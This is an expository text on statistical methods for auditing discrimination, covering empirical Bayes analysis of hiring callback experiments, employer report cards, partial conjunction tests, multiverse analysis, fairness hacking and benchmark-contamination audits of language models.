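Kline and Walters (2021), in *Reasonable Doubt*, treat each job as a very small experiment and use the results from all the jobs to interpret each one. They reanalysed data from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and two later ones, and found very little discrimination in most jobs but heavy discrimination in a few.

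### Four applications and two callbacks

Suppose an employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two white-named applicants. If the employer ignores names, each of the six possible pairs of applicants is equally likely to get the calls, so the probability of this result is 1/6. This is the smallest one-sided p-value that four such applications can give, so a test of one job alone cannot reach 0.05.

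The other jobs provide information about how common discrimination is. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, an earlier version of the paper, work through the Boston and Chicago data. For every 100 jobs that called exactly two applicants, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Jobs that ignore names would call only the two Black-named applicants a sixth of the time. That split made up only about 10 of the 100 cases, so at most about 62 of the jobs can have ignored names, since a sixth of 62 is about 10.
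2. Using the results for jobs with other numbers of callbacks as well lowers this limit to 56.
3. About 9 of those 56 jobs, a sixth, would call only the two white-named applicants by chance.
4. In fact, 34 of the 100 jobs did so. At most 9 of the 34 therefore ignored names.

In one line,

$$P(\text{no discrimination} \mid \text{only the two white names called}) \leq \frac{\tfrac{1}{6}\times 0.56}{0.34} \approx 0.27$$

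After small revisions, Kline and Walters estimate that at least 72% of such jobs discriminate. In a newer experiment, which applied to 2,305 jobs for recent graduates, the figure is at least 85%. The callback pattern and its p-value of 1/6 are the same in both experiments, but discrimination was more common among the graduate jobs. At least 68% of the graduate jobs that called two applicants discriminated against Black applicants, compared with at least 44% in Boston and Chicago. If only 5% of the jobs that called two applicants had discriminated, there would have been at least a 76% chance that a job with this pattern did not discriminate.

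This method is called empirical Bayes. Bayes' rule combines a prior probability with new evidence to give an updated, or posterior, probability. In the empirical version, the prior comes from data on similar cases instead of from the auditor's judgement.

"At least 85%" is less firm than it sounds, because the minimum is itself an estimate. Kline and Walters also fitted a simpler model to the graduate data, in which 17% of jobs discriminate severely and the rest not at all. In that model, only 62% of the jobs that called just the two white-named applicants discriminate. The model fits the data to within sampling error, so the true figure could be well below 85%. The estimated minimum also depends on the grid of points used to approximate the unknown distribution of callback rates. In their published supplement, the minimum share of discriminators among graduate jobs with two callbacks ranged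 from 55% to 79% across different grids, and their preferred grid gave 70%.

### Ten applications instead of four

Kline and Walters used the simpler model to simulate a regulator who investigates a job only if it has at least an 80% probability of discriminating.

| Applications per job | Discriminating jobs detected | Other jobs wrongly investigated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white-named, 2 Black-named | almost none | almost none |
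| 5 white-named, 5 Black-named | about 7.5% | under 0.2% |
| 5 weaker white-named, 5 stronger Black-named | almost 10% | under 0.2% |

The last design detects more employers that discriminate because there are few innocent reasons to prefer weak applicants with white-sounding names to strong applicants with Black-sounding names. But it works only if an earlier experiment has measured how much race and applicant quality each affect callbacks.

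In a market of 10,000 jobs, about 1,700 would discriminate. With five applications of each kind, the regulator would investigate about 130 of them and wrongly investigate at most 17 others. The list would be mostly accurate, but it would leave out more than 1,500 discriminating jobs.

The regulator might instead investigate every job with a p-value below 0.01. Kline and Walters find that most of these investigations would be mistaken. A 1% false-positive rate among 8,300 innocent jobs produces 83 false accusations, so they are the majority unless the test detects at least 5% of the discriminators. (The 1% is a share of all innocent jobs, including the many that call nobody. That is how a rule based on four applications can meet it, even though the split between two callbacks never has a p-value below 1/6.)

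With four applications per job, Kline and Walters calculate that the rule is equivalent to investigating any job with at least a 33% probability of discriminating. Two out of three investigations of jobs at that threshold would therefore be mistaken. The share of mistakes seems lower across the whole list. The estimates in their model imply that the rule would detect about 7% of the discriminators, or roughly 125 jobs, and that about 40% of the accusations would be false, far above the 1% that a reader might expect from the significance level.

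The share of accusations that are false also rises as discrimination becomes rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 jobs discriminated and the test still detected 7% of them, it would produce 7 correct accusations and 99 false ones. A cutoff on the posterior probability avoids this problem if the prior is right. If every investigated job then has at least an 80% probability of discriminating, at most 20% of the investigations are mistaken on average, however rare discrimination is.

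Since the data don't fully determine the prior, Kline and Walters also considered a cautious regulator who prepares for the worst distribution of callback rates that the data allow. This regulator would raise the cutoff slightly, from 80% to 83%. In the 2019 version, the cautious regulator would instead lower the cutoff to 18% and carry out many more investigations. Every missed discriminator counted as equally harmful in that version, so the worst case was widespread undetected discrimination, even if most of it was slight. In the later version, the harm depends on how severe the discrimination is, and slight cases no longer justify the cost of an investigation. The right cutoff thus depends on how the regulator values different harms, which callback data can't determine.

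### A thousand applications per company

An auditor can gather far more evidence by judging whole companies instead of single jobs. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 openings at 108 large companies. The target was 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, with eight applications per job. Companies contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points after allowing for sampling error.

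Even 1,000 applications to one company leave considerable doubt about its gap. If the applications were independent, the standard error would be about 2.7 points, which is larger than the average gap. Pairing probably makes the standard error smaller, but the gap measured at a single company could still be due largely to chance.

Kline and colleagues therefore combined each company's results with an estimate of how many companies discriminate. Holding the false discovery rate to 5%, they flagged 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and at least 22 of those flags should be correct. The 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the contacts that Black applicants lost in the experiment.

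The same method identified only one company as discriminating against men and none as discriminating against women, although gender gaps varied more between companies than racial gaps did. The researchers estimate that fewer companies discriminate by gender than by race, so the prior probability for each company is lower and the method requires stronger results from a company to identify it.

Evidence that a company discriminates also does not show that each of its branches does. Kline and colleagues estimate that discrimination against Black applicants occurs in at least 20% of the jobs at the 23 companies, compared with at least 7% of all jobs in the experiment. An applicant turned down by one branch would need other evidence about that branch. Such statistics could help an agency choose whom to investigate, but it is unclear whether they would be enough to win a discrimination case.

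### Grading 97 employers

*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named the companies for the first time and graded 97 of them. Readers use a report card to compare companies, so the grades are designed to limit the risk of putting two companies in the wrong order.

For each pair of companies, they calculate the posterior probability that one discriminates more than the other. Giving that company the worse grade earns λ points if the order is right and costs 1 point if it is wrong. Giving both the same grade scores zero. If the probability is π, a different grade is worthwhile when λπ is greater than 1 − π, or

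$$\pi > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, any probability above 50% is enough, and every company gets its own grade. This gives readers the most information but produces the most errors. Kline and colleagues chose λ = 0.25, which requires 80% confidence and leaves many companies tied. Because the grades must be consistent across all pairs, the 80% rule does not decide each pair separately. The final grades are the set with the best expected total score.

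They produced one set of grades without using industry and another that also took account of how other companies in the same industry behaved.

| | Without industry | With industry |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grades | 3 | 4 |
| Companies with the worst grade | 2 | 9 |
| Share of all pairs in the wrong order | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Rank correlation with true discrimination | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Variation between companies explained | about 25% | 70% |

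The error rates look low partly because pairs with the same grade can't count as errors. The rank correlation here is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the figures imply that 29% of pairs had different grades without industry, and about 14% of those were in the wrong order. With industry, 57% of pairs had different grades, and about 10% of those were in the wrong order. Adding industry therefore made the comparisons more reliable, and the overall error rate rose only because many more pairs had different grades.

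When the grades don't take industry into account, companies with the worst grade contacted white-named applicants an estimated 24% more often than Black-named ones, compared with 3% for companies with the best grade.

### Judging one employer by the others

The calculations for individual jobs rest on two assumptions. The first is that callbacks are independent, so an employer's response to one application doesn't depend on the others it receives. An employer who calls the first qualified applicant and ignores the rest would violate this. In the graduate data, Kline and Walters tested whether the characteristics of the other three applications affected an applicant's chance of a callback, and a joint test of 12 characteristics gave p = 0.45. In an experiment in Mexico City with eight applications per job, they tested whether the order of callbacks showed any pattern, and got p = 0.57.

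These results are reassuring but not conclusive. For race, the estimated effect of having three Black-named competitors instead of none was −1.9 points, with an interval from about −7 to +3. The racial gap in that experiment was 2.6 points, and an effect that large is well within the interval. Kline and Walters also knew of no experiment that had sent more than eight applications to a job, so nobody had tested the assumption for the ten they recommend.

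The second assumption is that the jobs are random draws from a common population. A prior estimated from graduate jobs on one website may be wrong for warehouse jobs, or for jobs on the same website ten years later. An auditor who uses it for those jobs could be confident that the wrong employers discriminate.

Even if both assumptions hold, an employer could object that the auditor is judging it partly by what other employers did. From the Boston and Chicago data, Kline and Walters estimate that at least 21% of the employers that called all four applicants discriminate, although nothing in those employers' own records favours either race. The estimate comes entirely from how many applicants each of them called and how other employers behaved.

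Kline and Walters argue that it is rational to combine an employer's own callbacks with evidence about other employers. If no employer in a market discriminated, even the most suspicious callbacks would be due to chance. If every employer did, an auditor could conclude that any one of them discriminated without seeing its callbacks. Real markets lie between these extremes, so ignoring the other employers discards relevant information. Kline and Walters also point out that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, already relies on human judgement to decide which complaints to investigate, and an explicit calculation could support or replace that judgement.

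This is a good defence of using the method to choose which employers to investigate, because the investigator can then collect evidence about each one. It is a weaker defence of publishing grades. Kline and colleagues state that their report card is not a legal assessment, but they also hope that reactions from customers, employees and company leaders will change behaviour faster than enforcement does. Those reactions can harm a company even if nobody investigates further. When the researchers took industry into account, seven more companies received the worst grade, although their own callbacks had not changed. A company in a badly graded industry then needs better results than companies elsewhere to earn a good grade, so a fair report card should publish grades with and without the industry adjustment, along with each company's own gap and margin of error.

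## What does it show when a conclusion holds in every setting?

A report card with two sets of grades lets readers see whether a company's grade depends on the industry adjustment. Auditors can check their other choices in the same way, including the number of pairs, the cutoff, the metric, the random seed and the explanation method. A setting is one combination of these choices. Under the all-settings rule, the auditor reports a gap only if it is significant and in the same direction in every setting tested.

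This rule needs no correction for multiple tests. If the conclusion is wrong, at least one setting has no gap in the reported direction. Call it setting j. The auditor makes the mistake only if every test is significant, including the one in setting j, so

$$P(\text{all } m \text{ tests significant}) \leq P(p_j \leq \alpha) \leq \alpha$$

The bound holds for any number of settings, however much their data overlap. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and Goldwasser and Hooker's check of the top k features relies on the same argument.

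An auditor who reports a gap when at least one setting is significant needs a correction, such as Bonferroni or the maximum-statistic method. Without one, an auditor who tests five independent settings with no gap in any of them would have a 23% chance of a false finding.

### What unanimity costs

If each of three independent tests has 80% power, all three succeed only 51% of the time, because 0.8³ = 0.512. Tests in settings that reuse the same applicants tend to succeed or fail together, so requiring all of them to succeed reduces power less. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the z values of any two settings.

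| Settings, each with 80% power | All significant, independent | All significant, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 72% |
| 5 | 33% | 69% |
| 10 | 11% | 64% |

To restore an 80% chance that three independent tests all detect a real effect, each test needs 93% power, which takes about 50% more pairs. The hiring model with the 4-point gap would need about 1,460 pairs per setting instead of 980.

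The loss is much greater when one of the tests is weak. For an example from outside fairness, *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) checks whether a language model does well on a published test because it saw the questions in training. The audit compares the model's accuracy on 200 published questions with its accuracy on rewritten versions. Rewriting can make a question harder even for a model that never saw the original, so the audit makes the same comparison on unpublished questions and subtracts that difference from the first. It reports an advantage only if the intervals for the raw and adjusted differences both exclude zero.

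In simulations with a planted 10-point advantage, the raw interval alone detected the advantage in 96% of audits of mathematics questions and 100% of audits of science questions. Requiring both the raw and adjusted intervals to detect it cut these rates to 5% and 11%, mainly because the adjustment used only 60 unpublished mathematics questions and 40 science questions, which made the adjusted interval very wide. With 800 published and 200 unpublished questions, the stricter rule would detect the advantage in 58% and 87% of audits.

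The second interval is useful because the raw difference can't separate prior exposure from a harder rewrite. The rule's false-claim rate was also at most 0.4% when there was no advantage. But a model could pass the audit at the audit's original size and still have a large advantage.

### At least three settings out of five

Suppose five settings give p-values of 0.002, 0.004, 0.011, 0.03 and 0.20. The all-settings rule fails because of the 0.20. Four of the five results are significant, but the auditor can't claim with 95% confidence that four settings have a gap, because every test adds a chance of a false positive. In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) warn against counting significant results this way, which was common among researchers who compared two programs on many datasets.

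In 2008, Benjamini and Heller published a valid way to test whether an effect is present in at least u of m settings. One use was in brain scanning, where researchers wanted to find places that were active in at least u of several tasks. For an audit, the null hypothesis, called the partial conjunction null, is that fewer than u of the m settings have a gap. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) states this equivalently as at least m − u + 1 settings having no gap.

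Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, summarise the method: ignore the u − 1 smallest p-values and test whether all the remaining settings could be free of a gap. With Bonferroni, the auditor multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number of p-values that remain:

$$p_{u/m} = (m-u+1)\,p_{(u)}$$

| Claim | Smallest remaining p-value | Multiply by | Result |
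|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.010 |
| At least 2 of 5 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.011 | 3 | 0.033 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 0.03 | 2 | 0.060 |
| All 5 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

The auditor works down the table and stops at the first result above 0.05, so these data support a gap in at least three settings but not in four.

To see why this works, suppose only two settings have a gap. The auditor wrongly claims three only if the third-smallest p-value is at most 0.05/3. At most two of the three smallest p-values can come from the settings with a gap, so at least one must come from the three settings without a gap. The chance that at least one of those three settings produces a p-value that small is at most 3 × 0.05/3 = 5%.

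The last row of the table is the all-settings rule. Bogomolov (2021) notes in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* that when u equals m, the method compares the largest p-value with α. The Bonferroni version uses the same cutoffs as Holm's method, so the auditor can say which three settings have a gap.

A more powerful version uses Fisher's method, which multiplies the remaining p-values together and calculates how often chance would make the product so small. For the claim that the conclusion holds in at least four settings, the remaining p-values are 0.03 and 0.20, and Fisher's method gives 0.037. The auditor could then make that claim but couldn't name the fourth setting. But Fisher's method requires independent tests, and settings that reuse the same applicants aren't independent. Dror and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni version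 in that case.

The count treats all settings as equally important. If the 0.20 comes from the cutoff the employer uses, gaps at three other cutoffs don't make up for it. The count also rises if the auditor adds near-copies of a setting that already supports the conclusion, so "three of five" means little when the three differ only in their random seed.

### Why not require significance at every sample size?

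The all-settings rule works poorly when the settings are sample sizes. For the hiring model's 4-point gap, power is about 14% with 100 pairs, 52% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. An auditor who requires significance at all three sizes has at most about a 14% chance of reporting the gap, because the test with 100 pairs must also be significant.

Wang and colleagues' pair-count experiment started at 10 pairs. With a discordant share of 20%, 10 pairs contain two discordant pairs on average, and the exact McNemar test can't reach 0.05 with fewer than six discordant pairs. A rule that required the gap to be significant in every setting, including this one, would almost never report it.

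A better check uses only sample sizes with adequate power and asks whether the gap keeps its direction and roughly its size. Some movement is normal. If the first 1,000 pairs are part of a sample of 2,000, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.20\left(\frac{1}{1000}-\frac{1}{2000}\right)} = 0.01$$

or 1 percentage point. A change from 4 points to 3 is therefore unremarkable. A change from 4 points to 1 suggests that the later pairs differ from the earlier ones, perhaps because the matches got worse.

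A gap that is not significant in any setting doesn't establish fairness. If an auditor tested the hiring model on separate samples of 100, 200 and 300 pairs, all three results would be non-significant about 43% of the time, even though the gap is real. To show that the gap is small in every setting, the auditor needs an equivalence test in each one. If every equivalence test passes at the 0.05 level, the auditor can claim that all the gaps are within the margin, with no further correction, because the all-settings argument applies here too.

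### Trying every combination of choices

Psychologists developed multiverse analysis because they worried that their findings depended on arbitrary decisions about data. The analyst lists the defensible options for each decision, runs the analysis for every combination and examines all the results together.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, applied the idea to models that predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine decisions about how to build the model produced 61,440 combinations. They then evaluated every model in 28 ways by combining three choices:

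- compare white people with everyone else, or compare all racial groups and take the largest difference
- keep certain racial groups in the test data, or remove them
- use all the test data, or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens

The fairness score was the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates, on a scale from 0 (equal) to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9, although the model and its predictions stayed the same. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the main evaluation and 0 in another.

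Small numbers probably explain much of this. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, which would be three people in a test set of 30,000. With so few people, a group's true positive rate can easily be 0% or 100%, which pushes the largest difference between groups towards 1. A score of exactly 0 also suggests small numbers, because two groups almost never have identical error rates in a large sample. Comparing white people with everyone else removes most of the noise, but it can hide harm to a small group. The 28 scores therefore measure several different things with very different precision, so their range isn't a measure of uncertainty about one quantity.

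The multiverse of models helps find influential choices that nobody thought important. The most influential was the method of dividing records between training and test data, which accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the fairness score, though few audits would mention it. Simson and colleagues also found that testing a random 1% of the combinations identified the most influential decisions almost as well as testing all of them, so an auditor with limited computing power can still find these decisions.

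### Fairness hacking and d-hacking

If 28 defensible evaluations give very different scores, a company can run them all and publish the best score. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two forms of this practice. In the first, the company keeps one metric and adds or removes protected attributes until it gets the result it wants. The developer who added tests for birth months to hide a gap against women did this. In the second, the company keeps the attributes and searches for a favourable metric.

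Fairness hacking has been compared with p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until something is significant. But a researcher usually wants a significant result, while a company under audit usually wants a non-significant one. The all-settings rule makes it hard to accuse a fair company by picking a convenient setting. However, an unfair company that can choose the settings can easily avoid a finding, since including a single setting with 50 pairs will usually prevent one.

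Corrections for multiple testing can deal with many attributes but not with many metrics, because two metrics can disagree even when neither result is due to chance. The COMPAS score is the standard example. The news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to get a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both statements were correct, and when the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, a score generally can't satisfy both standards. Meding and Hagendorff don't accuse either side of hacking. More data would only confirm both results, so someone has to decide which standard applies.

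Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, describe a related problem in choosing a model. If a company trains many models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that gap may be small only by chance in the sample used. The researchers trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women, and repeated this on ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. On mortgage data from Boston, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.08 points, about twice that of the other three types. On one of the ten divisions, its gap was only 6.74 points, the smallest of the four. A company that published only the results from that division could present the type with the largest average gap as the fairest.

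The second dataset, German Credit, is a weaker example. Logistic regression again had the largest average gap, but all four averages were between 8.1 and 9.2 points, so there was little real difference to hide. The reported accuracies imply a test set of 200 people, which is small enough for a fair model to show an absolute gap of several points by chance. On one division of the data, logistic regression had a gap of 0.8 points, which an honest auditor could also have found by chance.

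### Testing all the settings together

A specification curve is a graph of a multiverse analysis. The auditor plots the settings in order of the size of the gap and marks the choices behind each one. If all the settings that exclude small groups are at one end, readers can see that this choice strongly affects the size of the gap.

Without a joint test, though, readers can't tell whether chance would often produce a similar curve. Suppose nine of 28 settings are significant. If there were no gap and the settings were independent, nine or more would be significant in only about six audits in a million. But if the z values had a correlation of 0.9, this would happen in about 6% of audits of a fair system, because a sample that shows a false gap in one setting tends to show one in many others.

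With counterfactual pairs, the auditor can account for the overlap between settings by using the same shuffles as in Westfall and Young's method. After each shuffle, the auditor records one summary of all the settings, such as the median gap or the number of significant results, instead of the largest statistic. Comparing the real summary with the shuffled ones gives one p-value for the whole multiverse. The auditor should choose the summary in advance, since picking the best of several is another form of p-hacking. A significant joint test supports only the claim that at least one setting has a gap. To claim a gap in most settings or in all of them, the auditor still needs the partial conjunction method or the all-settings rule.

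### How often do verdicts change?

Even the method of calculating a confidence interval can change an audit's conclusion. In one selected simulation, Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed the gap in true positive rates between two groups, and compared two ways of computing a 95% interval from bootstrap samples. The percentile method takes the middle 95% of the resampled estimates, and the basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate. For example, if the estimate is −2.0 points and the percentile interval runs from −3.2 to 0.2, the basic interval runs from −4.2 to −0.8. With a margin of 0.5 points, only the basic interval supports the claim that the gap has shrunk.

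| Interval method | Correct decisions | Incorrect decisions | Inconclusive | Intervals containing the true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 92.20% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 84.55% |

The basic method produced nearly five times as many correct decisions, but the share of conclusive verdicts that were wrong rose from 3.7% to 10.3%. Thirteen of the 43 errors were false claims that the gap had shrunk, which could lead a company to stop looking for a problem. The basic method isn't always less reliable. Across 64 other simulated configurations, its intervals contained the true change less often in 41, more often in 19 and equally often in four.

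Requiring the methods to agree would have helped very little here. Ceross and Zhu also tried a third method, which uses smaller bootstrap samples, and all three of the percentile method's errors also occurred with both alternatives. An auditor who accepted only unanimous verdicts would have made 77 correct decisions and the same three mistakes, which is almost the same result as using the percentile method alone.

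Rounding can also change a verdict, and it depends on the chip, the software and the number format. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the models, records and cutoffs fixed and varied only how computers ran the models. When they changed only the arithmetic, a language model with 4 billion parameters changed at most 41 of its 204,204 decisions on any one chip. None of the 228 verdicts in their planned tests, which included verdicts for simpler models, changed.

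Reduced-precision formats, which companies use to run models more cheaply, had larger effects. In Zhang and Chu's main pass-or-fail test, a model passed if its gap was at most 5 points. For 17 verdicts, the 95% interval for the gap included 5 points, so the data were insufficient to determine whether the model should pass. Reduced precision changed six of these verdicts and none of the other 43, whose intervals lay entirely on one side of 5 points.

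Zhang and Chu made this division after seeing the results. They then fixed a rule in advance for a second language model and found a similar pattern, in which two of five unsettled verdicts changed and none of 15 settled ones did. The pattern has exceptions, such as one low-precision format that turned a fail into a pass at another cutoff for the first model, although the original interval ran from 6.5 to 8.1 points. An ordinary confidence interval therefore seems to be a good but imperfect guide to which verdicts are fragile.

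The second model also shows how a better score can mislead. In a low-precision format, the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, enough to pass, but mostly because the model selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When Zhang and Chu made it select 45% again, the gap was 5.4 points and it failed.

A count of changed verdicts should be compared with a baseline. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare five ways of training or adjusting a model and recommend one. He hid some or all of the race and sex labels during training and adjustment, but kept them for the evaluation. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons when labels were hidden, and in 53.8% when he kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed. The 37.3% alone therefore doesn't show that missing labels seriously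 disrupt audits.

Tomar points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a rerun also drew different records, while hiding labels left the records the same. A rerun on fixed records would probably change fewer recommendations. Still, a recommendation that changes in about half of all reruns was not well supported. Near-ties explain some of the changes. When Tomar counted only changes in which the recommended method led by at least 1 percentage point in both audits, the 37.3% fell to 18.1%.

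With no labels, the recommendation changed 60.2% of the time, more often than on a rerun. This was an artefact of tie-breaking, because two of the five methods then produce exactly the same predictions as ordinary training, and the audit broke the tie alphabetically. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure to 43.7%.

### Errors that every setting shares

The measured gap in a setting has three parts:

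$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + \text{shared error} + \text{error specific to the setting}$$

Agreement between settings is evidence against only the last part. Suppose a lender treats men and women alike, but the auditor's matched men earn more than the matched women, which produces a 3-point difference in approvals. If 20% of pairs are discordant, 2,000 pairs give a z of about 3, and changing the random seed or the interval method will barely affect it. With 8,000 pairs, z is about 6. The gap would easily pass the all-settings rule, even though it comes from the difference in income and not from unequal treatment.

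This doesn't contradict the proof of the rule. The proof assumes that in a setting without a real gap, the p-value is at or below α no more than 5% of the time. Bad matches and biased records both break that assumption in every setting at once. For example, if a bank recorded more missed payments by Black customers because it monitored their accounts more closely, every metric that treats those records as the truth would be wrong in the same direction.

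Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, measured a shared error of this kind in simulated cities. Their audit compares similar people who live in different areas and counts the pairs in which the person from the area with more protected-group residents gets the worse outcome. Even a fair system produces some of these pairs by chance, and the number depends on who lives where. An auditor who applies one city's threshold for "unfair" to another city can therefore call a fair system unfair. This happened in up to 21.0% of audits of fair systems, instead of the intended 5%.

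The problem persisted when Jafta and colleagues varied the sample size and the geographical pattern of outcomes, and it became relatively worse in larger samples. An auditor who repeated the audit at several sample sizes with the same borrowed threshold would get consistent results that gave no sign of the error. Calculating a new threshold from each city's own population reduced false accusations to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but power also fell slightly, from 27.4% to 22.4%.

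An error shared by every setting can also hide a real problem. Opoku and Banahene found no sign that any of five language models had an advantage on published questions. The conclusion stayed the same when they gave all five models more room to write out their mathematics answers and scored the science questions differently. But every version of the audit compared original questions with rewritten ones. When they deliberately trained four small models on 100 of the mathematics questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on those questions and by 19 on unseen rewrites, so the comparison could detect only the 6-point difference. On the science questions, where the rewrites kept the answer options unchanged, training one model on the questions and their correct answers raised accuracy by 49 points on the originals and 51 on the rewrites, so the comparison showed no advantage.

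Opoku and Banahene discovered this by planting a problem of known size and checking whether the audit found it. A fairness auditor can do the same by adding a known penalty against one group to a copy of the model's decisions. To check for bad matches, the auditor can keep the matched pairs but replace the lender's decisions with those of a simple rule that approves everyone above a certain income. The rule ignores sex, so any gap the audit reports between men and women comes from bad matches.
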